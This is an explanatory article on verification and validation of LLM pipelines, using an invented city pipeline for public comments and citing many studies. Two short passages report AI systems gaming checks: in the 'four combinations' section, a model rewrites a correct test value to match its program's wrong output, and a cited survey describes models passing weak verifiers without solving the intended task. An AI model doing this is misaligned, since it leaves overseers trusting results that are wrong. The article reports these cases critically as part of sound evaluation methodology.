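# Verification and validation of LLM-based systems, and how far their test results transfer

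## Two different questions about an LLM pipeline

Verification checks that a system conforms to its specification, the written account of what its builders set out to build and how it should run. Validation checks that the system's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. Engineers worked out the distinction for ordinary software, flight systems and computer simulations, and it applies equally to anything built around a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM pipeline is a chain of processing steps, at least one of which calls such a model. A pipeline can run exactly as specified and still produce output that is too inaccurate for its intended purpose.

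### A pipeline for public comments

Suppose a city plans a bus lane on a shopping street, asks residents for their views, and receives five thousand comments. The planners have written forty policy statements, such as "The city should keep on-street parking for residents", and want to know how many comments support each one. A typical comment reads: "My mother's carer drives in twice a day. Where is she meant to leave the car?" The comment clearly implies a view, but it doesn't state a policy position that a program could look up.

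The pipeline first sends the comment to an LLM with an instruction to restate it as a policy position. The instruction and the comment together make up the prompt, which is the whole text that the LLM receives. The LLM might return "The city should keep parking near homes for carers." It generates this answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every candidate token a numerical score at each step. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If candidate *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the probability of choosing it is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). The LLM is about 2.7 times as likely to choose a token that scores one point higher than another at a temperature of 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at 0.5. Near zero, it almost always chooses the highest-scoring token. At ordinary temperatures, the same comment can produce a different restatement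 on each run.

Next, a second model turns the restatement into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that represents the text. Similar texts should have embeddings that lie close together. The pipeline does the same for the forty policy statements, then compares the restatement with each one by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are treated as arrows in space. For lists **a** and **b**, this is **a**·**b** / (|**a**||**b**|). For example, with the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5, so the similarity is 0.96. Arrows that point the same way score 1 and arrows at right angles score 0, but how to interpret a score for two real texts depends on the embedding model.

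Three human coders have read 500 of the comments and matched each to a policy statement by hand. These matches are the reference standard, which the city will compare with the pipeline's output. The comparison needs a scoring rule that defines what counts as a match and how to combine matches into a result. Here, the pipeline selects the statement with the highest cosine similarity, provided it reaches 0.6, and scores a point if most of the coders chose the same statement.

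The pipeline's configuration is the full set of choices that define it: the LLM and its version, the wording of the prompts, the run settings, the embedding method and the scoring rule. Run settings are everything that governs a model call apart from the prompt, including the temperature, the random seed, the limit on answer length, the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, the tools it may use and the software that serves it.

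The city is invented, but researchers have built pipelines for the same job. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) processed 4,322 submissions to a European Commission consultation on its planned Digital Fairness Act. Their pipeline produced 15,368 topic labels, each tied to a verbatim quotation from the submission. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs categorize 1,260 public comments on a US federal rule about the food that shops must stock to take part in SNAP, the national food-assistance programme.

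### What the two words mean

The software engineer Barry Boehm gave the distinction its best-known form in 1984, with the question "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. His formal definitions, which appear beside the two questions in UC Irvine's lecture slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), are narrower. Verification means determining whether the products of one phase of development fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase. Validation means evaluating the finished software for compliance with the software requirements. Both definitions are limited to meeting requirements, while the informal question about the "right product" also covers what somebody needs.

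Standards bodies have mostly tried to define that further step in terms of intended use. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical and electronic equipment, defines verification as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". Its definition of validation replaces the specified requirements with "the requirements for a specific intended use or application", and a note adds that several intended uses may call for several validations. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts the same definition of validation for AI from the quality-management standard ISO 9000.

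*Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a textbook chapter on safety-related software, points out that if "requirements" in the IEC wording means the written specification, there is no word for software that meets the specification but not the need. The IEC's own safety standard, IEC 61508, adds to the problem by treating software validation as confirming that the software satisfies its safety requirements specification. On that reading, the city could "validate" its pipeline without looking at what any resident wrote. Defining validation by the accuracy of the output for a purpose solves this problem, because a pipeline that follows its specification but misreads the comments is then verified but not valid.

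The chapter's author suggests that the standard wording makes most sense for a component that one company sells and another uses. The seller verifies that the component does task M, and the buyer validates that it does M under the conditions of its own system. The city gets its embedding models this way. The vendor may have tested its model thoroughly on general English, but the planners still have to find out whether it can distinguish between different parking complaints.

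In practice, people often combine the two checks. IEEE (2025), which publishes the main standard on the subject, describes a single set of processes that determine both conformity to requirements and fitness for intended use. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) noted that practitioners no longer tried to classify their activities as one or the other. Combining them is reasonable for a team whose overall aim is working software, but it is less helpful when somebody has to interpret a result, because the two checks need different evidence and lead to different repairs. Verifying the comment pipeline requires its specification, code and logs, while validating it requires people who have read the comments. A programmer is needed to fix a fault found in verification, but a fault found in validation may call for a different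 design or for giving up on the task.

Software tests can serve verification or validation. In the V-model, a common scheme for organizing development, each stage of design has a matching stage of testing. *VReAct* (2026) describes this pairing and applies it to LLM agents. Unit tests check the code against the detailed design, for example that the comment pipeline's cosine function returns 0.96 for (3, 4) and (4, 3). Integration tests check the system against the architecture, for example that the restatement of comment 412 is still labelled 412 when it reaches the embedding step. Acceptance tests check the system against the requirements, and they amount to validation only if those requirements record what the city needs to know.

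The vocabulary for AI systems is still changing. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly drafted a technical specification on the verification and validation of AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). They separate checks against specifications from checks against the needs of users and organizations, and claim only that "some AI systems" can be checked in either way. A second final draft was at the approval stage in February 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). In August 2026, NIST published *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) as a draft for comment, and the first question it listed was how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation for AI.

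### Sargent's four parts

A more detailed scheme comes from simulation, where modellers have long had to justify programs that imitate queues, factories or fire departments. Robert Sargent distinguishes the thing under study, a conceptual model of it (the assumptions and logic on paper) and a computerized model (the same logic as a running program). Errors can enter at each of these points and through the data, so *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2015) divides the work into four checks. The last column of the table below applies them to the city's pipeline.

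| Part | What one checks | In the comment pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual model validity | The underlying theories and assumptions are correct, and the representation of the problem is reasonable for the purpose | A comment has one main position; a one-sentence restatement preserves it; texts that take the same position have similar embeddings; the forty statements cover what residents want |
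| Computerized model verification | The program implements the conceptual model correctly | The code sends the agreed prompt to the agreed LLM version, computes the cosine correctly and keeps each result attached to its own comment |
| Operational validity | The output is accurate enough for the intended purpose, over the intended range of use | The pipeline's matches agree with the coders' often enough, for two-line notes and for ten-page letters |
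| Data validity | The data for building, testing and running the model are adequate and correct | The file of comments is complete and legible, and the coders' own matches contain few slips |

Only the second question is verification. The first deserves more attention than builders of LLM pipelines tend to give it, because they can often find a fault in the design before running anything. The city's design assumes one position per comment. A resident who welcomes the bus lane but objects to losing the loading bay holds two, and no prompt that demands a single position can keep both. For this stage, Sargent recommends face validation, in which people who know the subject judge whether the design is reasonable, and traces, in which the modeller follows individual cases through every step. A planner could lay out thirty comments, each beside its restatement and its five closest policy statements.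 An afternoon of this would probably reveal the problem with comments that express two positions.

Data validity matters because, as Sargent (1996) observes in *Verifying and Validating Simulation Models*, attempts to validate a model often fail because the data are inadequate. Public comments, for example, arrive as web forms, scanned letters and mass mailings with identical text. Before drawing the sample for one of their studies, Najera and colleagues removed duplicate form letters and comments with unreadable text. The coders' matches are also data, and if the coders misread the instructions, an accurate pipeline will look inaccurate.

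Sargent wrote for simulations, and his framework fits an LLM pipeline imperfectly. In his 2015 tutorial, a simulation is a structural model, which contains the logical and causal relationships of the real system, unlike an empirical model such as a regression, which a modeller develops purely from data. Like regressions, LLMs and embedding models learn from data, and nobody programmed them from a theory of how residents express themselves. Conceptual model validity therefore applies to the chain that the designers wrote down (restate, embed, compare). The learned models inside that chain are known mainly by their behaviour, so validation relies more on operational validity.

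*Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) uses an LLM to turn a description of an environmental problem into a model specification and then into Python code. It defines validation as checking that the specification is consistent with the description, and verification as showing by testing that the code works as intended. These are roughly what Sargent calls conceptual model validity and computerized model verification. Neither includes comparing the finished model's output with the real system, which would be a further step.

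### Valid for which purpose, and under which conditions

Sargent defines a model's validity relative to a purpose and a range of use. The purpose determines how accurate the model must be, and Sargent wants modellers to specify the required accuracy before development starts or very early in it. A model can meet this standard without being true, and some philosophers of science hold that validation in any stronger sense is impossible.

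Sargent recommends that modellers determine a model's validity for each question it has to answer. The city might want its pipeline to count support for each policy statement and to list every comment that raises a legal objection, so that its lawyers can reply. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 comments raise a legal objection. A pipeline that mishandles all 100 and gets everything else right agrees with careful readers 98 percent of the time. That is more than accurate enough for the count, but the lawyers could not use the list.

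Najera and colleagues found a gap of this sort in real comments. They compared the LLMs' judgements of stance (support or opposition) with their own hand classifications of 150 comments. All four models averaged between 92.7 and 95.6 percent accuracy across five wordings of the prompt. But the models also had to name each comment's main argument, and there one model sorted the 1,260 comments into an average of 137 themes and another into 237. High accuracy on stance is good evidence that such a pipeline can count supporters and opponents, but hardly any evidence that it gives officials a faithful picture of the arguments, which was the authors' concern.

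Validity depends just as much on the range of use, which Sargent describes as sets of experimental conditions. Each set gives values for the variables that define where the model should apply, and Sargent stresses that a model may be valid under one set and invalid under another. For the comment pipeline, those variables would include the language, length and subject of the comments and the list of statements to match. Agreement with the coders on short English comments about a bus lane establishes validity under those conditions, but does not show how the pipeline would do on long Spanish submissions to a housing consultation.

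The city changes the pipeline itself when it swaps in a newer LLM, rewords the prompt or replaces the embedding model. Such a change of configuration differs from a change of conditions, in which the city applies the same pipeline to different comments. Sargent says modellers must repeat both verification and validation after any change to the model. Few teams that rely on an LLM vendor can follow this rule fully, since the vendor may update the LLM without asking them, so they need some idea of which changes are likely to matter.

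### The four combinations

Since verification and operational validity are separate properties, a pipeline can have both, either or neither.

In the straightforward case, the code follows the specification, and the pipeline reaches 88 percent agreement with the coders on the kind of comments it will process, above the 85 percent the city asked for.

A pipeline can also conform to its specification and fail its purpose. Suppose the specification calls for one position per comment, and the code delivers exactly that and passes every test. But a third of the comments hold two positions, the restatement keeps only the first, and agreement with the coders stalls at 60 percent. IEEE's overview of the field, *System Verification And Validation*, describes how a system can pass every formal verification check and still not satisfy its users if the requirements missed what they needed. *CausalVerify*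 (2026) documents a similar failure in LLM-written statistics. The researchers had LLMs choose a method for estimating a causal effect, write the code and run it, then checked whether the result recovered the quantity the analysis was supposed to estimate. Code that runs smoothly but estimates the wrong quantity is harder to spot than code that crashes, and the researchers found that even choosing the reference design did not guarantee the right quantity.

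In the opposite case, a pipeline gives good answers because of a bug. Suppose the specification says that the LLM receives the whole comment, but a programming error passes it only the first hundred words. Most residents put their main point first and then digress, so the error removes much of the distracting text. Agreement with the coders is 88 percent, when it would have been 80 with the whole text. The output is accurate enough for these comments and this purpose, so the pipeline is operationally valid. But the city's published description doesn't match the pipeline it ran, and a second city that builds from the description will get the lower figure. The first city will also have trouble at its next consultation if business associations send long letters that open with a page about the association and don't reach their demands until page three. Validation alone would not have exposed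 the error, because the agreement figure was high enough.

The last case is a pipeline that fails on both counts. An indexing error shifts every result by one row, so each comment receives its neighbour's match and agreement falls to about chance level. Such an error is usually quick to find. It would be a mistake to conclude that restating and embedding comments does not work, since nobody has yet tried it.

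A pipeline's builders can be wrong about which combination it falls under. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), LLMs wrote programs for finite element analysis, a method for computing how structures deform under load, and wrote the tests for those programs. Many programs passed their own tests but failed the independent benchmark. In 71 of the failed cases (28.5 percent), the program and the calculations it was tested against shared an unexamined assumption or error. One model, Kimi K3, had the correct expected stress in its test but replaced it with a calculation that agreed with the program's wrong output. The program passed that test, then failed three of the benchmark's five checks.

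### Other uses of the same words

Three neighbouring fields use "validation" and "verifier" in senses that are easy to confuse with the ones above.

In machine learning, a validation set is labelled data that developers keep out of training and use to choose between versions of a model. If the city's team tries six prompts on 200 of the coded comments and keeps the one with the highest agreement, those 200 comments are its validation set. The winning score does not validate the pipeline, because that prompt may have come first partly through luck with those particular comments, so its score will tend to be too high. A fair figure has to come from coded comments that played no part in the choice, known as a test set. Simulation modellers have a similar practice, which Sargent calls historical data validation. They build the model with part of the data and use the rest to test whether it behaves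 as the real system does.

Despite its name, schema validation is a shallow kind of verification. It checks that data have the required form, for example that a file parses, that the field for the comment's number contains a number, and that no field is missing. *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (2026), a design for automated data analysis, uses both terms for one component, a "Verification Agent" that issues a "ValidationReport". The paper's sample report has the status "VALIDATED" although only the syntax and schema checks are marked true and the runtime check is marked false. Output can pass a schema check and still have the wrong content. In *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026), a test of LLM-generated electronic circuits, 98 percent of 150 circuits from GPT-4o mini had a valid schema, but only 74 percent agreed with the reference on which components the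 circuit should contain. For a second, stronger model the figures were 100 and 95.3 percent, so a schema check would still have missed the circuits that disagreed with the reference.

The third word, "verifier", usually means a program that scores a model's answers in LLM research. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes verification as attaching a second mechanism to check the model's claims. Some verifiers are trained models, and others are ordinary programs that run tests, parse the output or apply rules. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) dates trained verifiers for school-style mathematics problems to 2021, when researchers used them to rank candidate solutions; later versions score each step of a solution separately.

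Whether a verifier performs verification in the engineering sense depends on what it checks. A program that confirms that the LLM returned a single sentence checks the output against a specification. A program that compares the chosen policy statement with the coders' choice provides evidence for validation, even if it is called a verifier. Many verifiers do both, which can make their results harder to interpret. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026), the researchers worried that their exact-match verifiers would reject correct answers that were badly formatted. They reviewed the tasks that passed under one condition and failed under another, and found that the failures were substantive rather than formatting errors.

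A verifier also has its own specification, which may be poor. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the engineering of systems that train LLMs by rewarding good outputs, treats whether a verifier's acceptance conditions capture the intended task as a separate question. It cites a study of programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness, in which models raised their rate of verified success without implementing the intended solutions. All the proofs were sound, but the specifications were too weak to require those solutions.

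## What verification can and cannot establish

Most of the comment pipeline is ordinary software, so its builders can write down what each of those steps should do and test whether it does. The call to the LLM is much harder to verify, because the builders specify it in everyday language and leave most of what they want unsaid.

### Steps with a checkable specification

The specification for data loading is short. The city received 5,000 comments, so 5,000 records must reach the next step, each with its own number and full text. Common faults include a line break inside a comment, which can split it into two records, and the wrong character encoding, which turns "café" into "cafÃ©". A program can check the whole file for such faults, so nobody has to rely on a sample.

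The next step inserts each comment into the prompt. A programmer can build the prompts for a few comments and compare them, character by character, with versions prepared by hand. An automatic check can confirm that each of the 5,000 prompts contains the last words of its comment. This check would have caught the bug described earlier, which cut comments off after a hundred words.

The LLM's reply should have an agreed format, such as a single sentence with no preamble. The parser, which is the code that extracts the restatement from the reply, needs its own tests that cover empty replies and replies that open with "Here is the restatement:". The log should keep the prompt, the unprocessed reply, the model version, the run settings and the reason the model stopped writing. Without the unprocessed reply, nobody can tell a bad restatement from a good one that the parser extracted incorrectly.

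The remaining steps are arithmetic. A match requires a similarity of at least 0.6, so a test value of exactly 0.6 should count and 0.599 should not. Writing such tests often exposes gaps in the specification. For example, the city's scoring rule doesn't cover comments for which each of the three coders made a different choice.

Output can pass a format check and still lack required content. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that summarized the logs of industrial shifts in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Every summary was well-formed JSON, but none had content in all the required sections. The engineers then found that more than half of the output values already existed in the log, so ordinary code now copies those values, and the LLM only makes judgements such as which section a record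 belongs in. On 15 synthetic logs, this change raised the share of summaries with every required section filled in from 0 to 47 percent, and further fixes raised it to 100 percent. A summary that put a record in the wrong section would still pass this check.

### Why the LLM step resists

Verification can establish that the program sent the agreed prompt to the agreed model version with the agreed settings. It is harder to check whether the reply is what the builders wanted, because the prompt is usually the only specification. For example, the prompt "Restate this comment as a policy position" doesn't specify how to handle sarcasm, comments with two positions or comments with none. It also doesn't specify whether the restatement of a comment about carers and parking should mention carers or only parking.

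Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured what LLMs do about requirements that a prompt leaves out. They chose three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and collected 20 plausible requirements for each, such as warning travellers about the weather. The requirements came from published prompts, an LLM's list of likely failures and errors in actual outputs, and they kept only those that at least one of three annotators considered important. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, in rotation, so that every requirement was included in some prompts and left out of others. Scripts and LLM judges checked the outputs. On a sample, the LLM judges agreed with people 95.6 percent of the time.

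Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which three models met it by 22.6 percent on average. But in 41.1 percent of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. Models guessed format requirements well (70.7 percent of cases) but did poorly on those that apply only under some condition (22.9 percent). The conditional requirements are the greater worry for the city, since "if the comment holds two positions, keep both" is conditional.

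Correct guesses were also unstable. Performance on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as performance on stated ones. When the researchers compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, performance fell by more than 20 percent on 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost double the rate for stated ones. A pipeline may therefore meet a requirement that nobody wrote down, pass every test, and stop meeting that requirement after an update.

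The models met requirements less reliably when the prompt contained many of them, which limits the obvious remedy of stating everything. They met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may cope with longer lists. The prompts were also synthetic, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns may not fully hold in working applications.

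*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) analyses 47 programming problems on which a vaguer prompt consistently led to more correct code. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tests whether repeated runs reveal a gap in the instructions. For 50.3 to 73.0 percent of the underspecified tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark, ten runs produced programs that were indistinguishable in what they did. On those tasks the model kept to one reading, so the repeated runs did not reveal that another was possible.

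Unlike an ordinary requirements document, an LLM prompt is part of the system it specifies, so adding a sentence to it can change how the LLM handles every other instruction. The city would do better to keep its requirements in a separate list and treat the prompt as one attempt to meet them. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend that developers keep testing all the requirements they know of, including those they have chosen to leave out of the prompt.

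### A hard case: faithfulness

Suppose the city's list includes "The restatement must be faithful to the comment." It is not obvious whether checking this counts as verification or validation.

Faithfulness can be verified because it is a relation between two texts, the comment and its restatement, and the city has both. A checker can break the restatement into separate claims and ask whether the comment supports each one, without knowing what the planners will do with the results. Software can help with this. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) finds that a natural language inference model, which is trained to judge whether one text follows from another, can accurately tell whether a sentence contains a given proposition. Cosine similarity could not, because it came out between 0.68 and 0.71 whether or not the sentence contained the proposition. The city's own embedding step is therefore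 a poor candidate for this check.

The case for validation starts with the judgement needed to decide whether a restatement is "faithful". The LLM restated the comment about the mother's carer as "The city should keep parking near homes for carers." One careful reader would accept that, while another would object that the resident might be just as happy with a permit for the loading bay. How much the restatement may leave out also depends on its use. It can omit the resident's reasons if it is only used to count opinions, but the lawyers may need them.

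The city could replace "faithful" with a rule that a program can check, such as requiring every noun in the restatement to appear in the comment. "The carer should leave the car" passes that test but gets the resident's view wrong. The program would have verified that the restatement follows the rule, but the city would still have to validate the rule as a measure of faithfulness.

As worded, the requirement fits validation better than verification, because a reader has to judge meaning, with a use in mind, to decide whether it is met. Parts of it can still be verified. Bertaglia and colleagues attached verbatim quotations to their topic labels, and a program can confirm that each quotation occurs in the submission, but somebody still has to judge whether it supports the label. Sorting requirements in this way can be a separate step. The system in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to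 Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) separates requirements that can be checked formally from those that cannot, and translates only the former into formal queries.

### What a proof about a classifier guarantees

Formal verification replaces tests on sample inputs with a mathematical proof that covers every input in some region. For language, researchers have mostly applied it to small classifiers that assign a label to a text's embedding. The proof shows that every point in a chosen region of embedding space gets the same label. Such a proof is the strongest kind of verification available for a learned model, but what it establishes about sentences depends on which sentences have embeddings in that region.

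Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *NLP Verification* with two classifiers. One recognizes when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognizes medical questions. They took a sentence, generated variants by altering characters and words and by having an LLM rephrase it, and embedded them all as points. They drew a hyper-rectangle, a box in many dimensions, around these points. A solver then tried to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

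The proof can succeed even when the box contains a sentence that should have a different label. In one of the paper's examples, an LLM rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rephrasing omits the question of whether the user is talking to a machine. If its embedding lies in the box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it.

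Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error and measure it as a proportion:

embedding error = (boxes containing at least one sentence of the wrong class) / (all boxes)

To find such sentences, they embedded thousands of variants from the opposite class and checked whether any fell inside a box. In the worst result, 3 of 3,400 boxes (0.09 percent) contained one. Errors appeared in five of the seven set-ups for questions about machines and in none of the seven for medical questions. The authors conclude that the problem is real but does not seem severe.

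The 0.09 percent figure may be too reassuring. The solver had proved only 21.89 percent of the boxes in that set-up, about 744. The three errors appear to come from those boxes, since the count changes between classifiers tested on the same boxes. If so, the rate is 3 out of 744, or 0.4 percent. The search could also find errors only among the sentences the researchers tried. Nobody can list every sentence whose embedding lies in a box, because the embedding cannot be reversed. The variants were also not always sound. When two annotators reviewed 50 LLM rephrasings from the machine-question data, one judged that the original label still applied to 78 percent of them and the other to 70 percent.

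That study dates from 2024, and its method is still in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark built with it. Model size remains an obstacle. The 2024 paper put the best solver's limit at tens of millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while BERT, a small language model by current standards, has about 110 million. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) left BERT out of its tests for this reason.

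Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, reached a model with eight billion parameters by proving something only about its last layer. They studied classifiers that screen text for harmful content. The last layer multiplies each number *x*ᵢ in the model's internal representation of the text by a weight *w*ᵢ, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A higher total always gives a higher score, so the lowest score in a box comes from the corner with the lowest total:

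*z*ₘᵢₙ = Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*

Here *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the lower and upper edges of the box in dimension *i*. With weights 2 and −1, no constant, and a box from 1 to 3 in the first dimension and 0 to 1 in the second, the lowest total is 2 − 1 = 1, which converts to a score of 0.73. If the classifier flags everything above 0.5, it will flag every point in the box. If the second dimension instead runs from 0 to 4, the lowest total is 2 − 4 = −2, which converts to a score of 0.12, so the proof fails.

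The researchers drew boxes around the representations of 10,000 harmful texts, and the proof failed for all three classifiers in every arrangement of boxes they tried. The largest classifier had been 98.5 percent accurate on a test of 200 texts. The method cannot turn a failing point back into a sentence, so they ran the original texts through the classifiers and found harmful ones that scored as low as 0.002. A box that contains such a text will always fail, so ordinary testing would have exposed these errors without a proof.

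Another approach defines the region in terms of words, so that every point in it is a text. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies that a classifier's label will stay the same no matter how an attacker changes up to a set number of tokens. But changing a few words can greatly change the meaning. "The city should keep street parking" and "The city should scrap street parking" differ by one word, so a classifier of support and opposition should label them differently.

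All these proofs concern classifiers, and none would show that the city's LLM restates comments correctly. Casadio and colleagues propose placing a small verified classifier in front of an LLM to catch sensitive questions. The city could use one to send likely legal objections straight to its lawyers. It would still need to validate the classifier by testing whether it recognizes legal objections as residents phrase them.

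### When a broken format looks like a wrong answer

A software fault that verification should catch can look like a failed validation, because a scoring program often records a missing answer as wrong. The score then reflects both the model's ability and how well the surrounding software works.

Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, had eight LLMs judge code comments written by other models in five languages and return their verdicts in JSON. One judge, gpt-oss-20b, failed to produce usable JSON for more than 20 percent of prompts. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, a version of Qwen3 returned well-formed but empty JSON for more than 60 percent of the Polish prompts and more than 80 percent of the Dutch ones. The problem went away under other prompts.

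Scoring those empty replies as wrong would make the model look unable to judge Dutch. If the scoring program instead took an empty list of faults to mean that the judge had found none, a broken judge would look lenient. Katzy and colleagues measured these failures before comparing the judges with human experts, and argue that the comparison means little until the judges' output is reliable.

The choice of scoring rule can be enough to reverse a result. In *Probing Memes in LLMs*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models and scored their answers under two rules. The strict rule marked any answer in the wrong format as incorrect, while the lenient rule accepted correct answers in other recognizable formats. On MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, MiniMax-M1 gave 497 answers in the wrong format. It scored 97.2 percent under the lenient rule but could have scored at most 0.6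 percent under the strict one. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied at 98.8 percent under the lenient rule. Because Grok 4 gave 234 answers in the wrong format and GPT-5 gave none, the strict rule would have put them at least 45 points apart.

The appropriate score depends on the claim. The lenient score is better evidence of whether a model can solve the problems, while the strict score is closer to what a user would get from a system whose next step accepts only the specified format. Lenient parsing may pick up a number that isn't the model's answer, although Peng and colleagues checked their mathematics results by hand and found no such case. It also can't recover an answer that was never finished. GLM-4.5-Air hit the token limit on 506 of 5,399 general-knowledge questions, and both rules marked those replies as wrong.

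A fault like this could determine whether the pipeline reaches the 85 percent agreement the city asked for. Suppose that 60 of the 500 coded comments get empty replies and that the pipeline matches the coders on 374 of the other 440. Agreement is 74.8 percent if the empty replies count as errors and exactly 85 percent if they are left out. Neither figure is safe to use, because the empty replies may have come mostly from long comments, which could also be the hardest to restate. The city should find the cause, fix it and run those comments again.

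### Checks to complete before reading a validation result

Each of these checks relies on the ones before it, so the order matters.

1. Confirm that every comment reached the pipeline once, complete and legible.
2. Read several assembled prompts in full, and check automatically that every prompt contains its whole comment.
3. Compare the model version and run settings in the log with those in the specification.
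4. Count the replies that are missing, empty, cut off, refused or malformed, broken down by language and length of comment. Fix the causes and rerun the affected comments.
5. Compare a sample of unprocessed replies with what the parser extracted from them, including some that the scoring rule marked as wrong.
6. Run the similarity and scoring code on a few cases worked out by hand, including ties and values exactly at the threshold.
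7. Follow about twenty comments from the original file to the final score, and make sure that each result belongs to the right comment.
8. Calculate the score under both a strict and a lenient format rule. If the two differ by enough to change the verdict, go back to step 4.

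## What a validation compares the system with

Suppose the comment pipeline has passed all of those checks and agrees with the coders on 85 percent of the 500 coded comments. How useful that figure is depends on five things the city should have settled beforehand: the purpose, the range of intended use, the reference standard (here, the coders' matches), the measure of agreement and the pass mark. If the city chooses any of them badly, it can pass a pipeline that is unfit for its job or fail one that would have done it well.

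### How each choice can mislead

The purpose determines which errors matter. Suppose 250 of the coded comments favour keeping the parking, 250 favour removing it, and the pipeline gets 75 wrong. If the errors fall about equally on both sides, the totals are almost exactly right. If all 75 errors count opponents of the parking as supporters, the pipeline reports 325 to 175. Agreement is 85 percent in both cases. If the planners only need totals, a pass mark of 90 percent would needlessly reject the pipeline with balanced errors, and a pass mark of 80 percent would accept the one with one-sided errors.

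A sample that doesn't reflect the range of use can also make a system look less or more accurate than it is. Suppose the pipeline is correct on 90 percent of short web comments and 50 percent of long letters, and letters make up 5 percent of what the city receives. Its overall accuracy is 88 percent. A team that codes equal numbers of each will measure 70 percent, and a team that codes only web comments will measure 90 percent and learn nothing about the letters. Sampling extra letters is sensible if the team reports their results separately and weights them at 5 percent in the total.

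The reference standard has to be independent of the pipeline. If the coders read the one-sentence restatements instead of the comments to save time, they would repeat the LLM's mistake wherever it had misread a resident, and the mistake would be scored as correct. If they worked from an old draft of the forty statements, some of the pipeline's correct matches would be scored as errors.

The measure of agreement can be too strict or too lenient. If two of the forty statements say nearly the same thing about parking, an exact-match rule marks the system wrong for choosing the other one, even though no planner would care about the difference. A rule that gives credit for any statement about parking would accept one that says the opposite of what the resident wrote.

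The city fixed its pass mark of 85 percent in advance. Otherwise it could have looked at a result of 82 and decided that 80 was good enough. The result still depends on which 500 comments are sampled. A pipeline whose true agreement rate is 83 percent has about a 13 percent chance of reaching 85 percent on a random sample of that size, and one whose true rate is 87 percent has about an 8 percent chance of falling short. Coding more comments reduces both risks.

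Too few runs can produce a false pass as well. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, five times each. For 4,923 of the prompts, none of the five answers was unsafe. In a separate test with 150 runs per prompt, 790 of those 4,923 produced at least one unsafe answer. If a prompt fails with probability *p* on each run, all *N* runs succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. A prompt that fails 2 percent of the time therefore has a 90 percent chance of passing all five runs and a 5 percent chance of passing all 150. Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate of unsafe answers, which was 7.50 percent in the first test and 7.54 percent in the second, but far too few to identify the prompts that can produce an unsafe answer.

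### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who guess will still agree some of the time, and they will agree more often if both strongly favour one label. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction for this, is

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the observed proportion of agreement and *P*ₑ is the proportion one would expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. As *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* notes, agreement between a rater and a gold standard also goes by the name of validity, while agreement between two raters is often called reliability. The formula is the same for both.

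Suppose a coder and the pipeline each sort 200 comments into support and opposition, and each uses both labels 100 times. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If they agree on 85 percent of the comments, kappa is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70. Now suppose they sort the same comments by whether each raises a legal objection, and each finds 20 that do. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

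| | Support or opposition | Legal objection or none |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first label | 85 | 5 |
| Both choose the second label | 85 | 165 |
| They disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

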